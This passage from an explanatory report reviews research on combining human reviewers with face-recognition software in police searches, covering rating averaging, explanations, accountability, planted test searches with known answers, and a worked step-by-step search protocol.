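Another approach is to collect separate answers from the person and the software and average them. The person doesn't see the software's answer, so they can't defer to it. Phillips and colleagues' participants rated each pair of faces from −3, strong support for different people, to +3, strong support for the same person. All participants except the students had up to three months. The researchers then averaged the ratings. The scores below are medians, and guessing would score 50%.

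| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One student | 68% |
| Ten students, averaged | 88% |
| One super-recogniser | 83% |
| Two super-recognisers, averaged | 98% |
| One forensic examiner | 93% |
| Four forensic examiners, averaged | 100% |
| Best algorithm alone | 96% |
| One forensic examiner averaged with the best algorithm | 100% |

Averaging one examiner's judgments with the best algorithm's gave better results than averaging two examiners' judgments. Phillips and colleagues suggest that this is because people and software make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The median score for an examiner combined with the algorithm was 100%, but a test of 20 face pairs is too small to show that the combination never makes mistakes.

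To average a person's rating with a similarity score, researchers first put both on one scale. If s is the score for a pair, and the algorithm's scores on the test run from s_min to s_max, the rescaled score is

ŝ = 6 × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) − 3.

Suppose the scores run from 0.1 to 0.8 and a pair scores 0.66. The rescaled score is 1.8. If an examiner rates the same pair −1, the average of the two is 0.4, which weakly favours "same person". Someone still has to decide how high the average must be before police act on it.

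Averaging can also make the result worse. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, averaged each of 73 people's ratings with those of an algorithm that scored 94.7% alone. The pairs scored 96.2% on average, but about a quarter did worse than the algorithm, and the worst scored 87.4%. Averaging helped most when the person and the algorithm were about equally accurate, though people up to about nine percentage points less accurate than the algorithm could still help. Similarly, combining two doctors' diagnoses of breast or skin cancer beats the better doctor only when the two are about equally good.

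When the researchers averaged only the people within that range and used the algorithm alone in place of the others, the mean rose to 96.9%. That figure overstates the benefit a little because they chose the cut-off from the same data. The best cut-off for the 20 pairs from 2018 was about 19 points, so each department would have to find its own. Departments that promise a human check can't replace their weak reviewers with software, but they could replace them with better reviewers.

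These experiments used pairs that were hard for people and for older algorithms. A police search returns the strangers its algorithm scores as most similar to the person in the search image, so averaging in that score would partly count the same error twice. It would be better to use a score from another developer's algorithm. Averaging is well tested on pairs of good photographs, but not on candidate lists from surveillance stills.

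### Explanations, warnings and accountability

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested a simple form of explanation by adding a similarity percentage to the software's "match" or "mismatch" verdict. The 75 participants were about one percentage point more accurate overall with it. It did not help them when the verdict was wrong, although explanations are supposed to help people notice such errors.

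Kokje and colleagues told 94 students that a system was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, though it was the same system each time. The students' accuracy did not differ significantly between the three descriptions. When the system was wrong, they did worse than people without advice.

Research in other fields is not much more encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, and explanations of the AI's output made no clear difference.

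Warnings are easy to give but have a weak effect. The students in Fysh and Bindemann's study followed labels they had been told to ignore. Working conditions may matter more. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports that people rely on the software more when they have less time.

There is better evidence for holding people accountable, though it doesn't come from face searches. In another flight simulation, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors, but those accountable for something else, such as response time, did not. A detective who has to explain each arrest may therefore check a match more carefully than one whose supervisor counts solved cases.

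### Planting searches with known answers

Reviewers rarely learn whether they were right, so a department can't tell a careful reviewer from one who approves almost everything. Mixing test cases with known answers into the real ones would show the difference. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Rath and colleagues describe a version for forensic laboratories. A go-between gives the examiner two pairs of samples, one from the case and one made up, without saying which is which. The laboratory knows the right answer for the made-up pair. Unlike fillers, the made-up pair doesn't make the real comparison harder. Nobody has tested this method yet.

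For face searches, a department could film a volunteer on a shop camera, make sure that no photo of the volunteer is in the gallery, and submit the still as an ordinary request. Every candidate would then be wrong. If a reviewer rejects all the candidates in n such searches, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

After 30 perfect results, p is about 10%. A small unit would need months of planted searches to learn much about one person, but it could learn about the whole unit sooner by combining everyone's results.

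Planted searches might also keep reviewers alert. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when 10% of pairs were mismatched, but a quarter when 50% were. Kokje and colleagues found that the share of mismatched pairs had no significant effect on accuracy, although participants leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare. Planting is therefore a sound way to measure vigilance, but it has not yet been shown to improve it. The main danger is that a planted candidate could reach a detective as a real suspect, so someone outside the review has to stop the case first.

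### One search through a complete protocol

Suppose a man steals phones from a shop and two cameras record him. The table lists, in order, the procedures that seem most worthwhile in a search for him. *Forensic Facial Comparison* recommends a similar order, starting with a check of image quality and ending with verification.

| Step | What happens in this search | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
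| Refuse poor images | The analyst rejects a ceiling-camera still with 8 pixels between the eyes and accepts one from the till with 70 | Tested on faces, though no study fixes the exact cut-off |
| Describe the probe | The analyst records a scar through the left eyebrow before running the search | Tested in other fields |
| Limit the list | The software returns at most ten faces, all above a threshold | Tested on faces |
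| Hide ranks and shuffle | The reviewer sees ten unnamed faces in random order | Tested on fingerprints |
| Use a reviewer with proven ability | The reviewer picks one man, with moderate confidence | Tested on faces |
| Verify blind | A second reviewer gets all ten faces in a new order and picks the same man | Bias from earlier answers tested on faces; blind verification itself untested in face searches |
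| Reveal the software's output | Both learn that he ranked third, and neither changes the answer | Tested in other fields |
| Report the whole result | The detective receives the still, the ten faces, the rank and both confidence ratings | Proposed |
| Look for other evidence | The detective finds that an account in the man's name sold one of the stolen phones that evening | Supported by probability and by the known wrongful arrests, but not by a trial |
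| Record the reason for arrest | The detective writes down why the evidence would justify an arrest even without the face match | Proposed; accountability tested in other fields |

If the first reviewer had rejected all ten faces, the search would have ended with no lead. If the two reviewers had picked different men, the unit would have reported the disagreement and named nobody. The detective does not show a witness any photo until after finding other evidence.

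The protocol would let some offenders go. At the rates in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, two reviewers who must both accept a match would accept 45–67% of offenders and 4–21% of lookalikes, depending on how independent their judgements are. If a search for other evidence then implicated 90% of the remaining offenders and 1% of the remaining lookalikes, the protocol would lead to the arrest of 40–60% of the offenders whom the software found and 0.04–0.2% of the lookalikes.

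These rates are only illustrative, but they are still useful for comparing the steps. Together, the two reviewers cut the number of innocent people at risk by a factor of 5 to 23, while the search for other evidence cuts it by a factor of 100.
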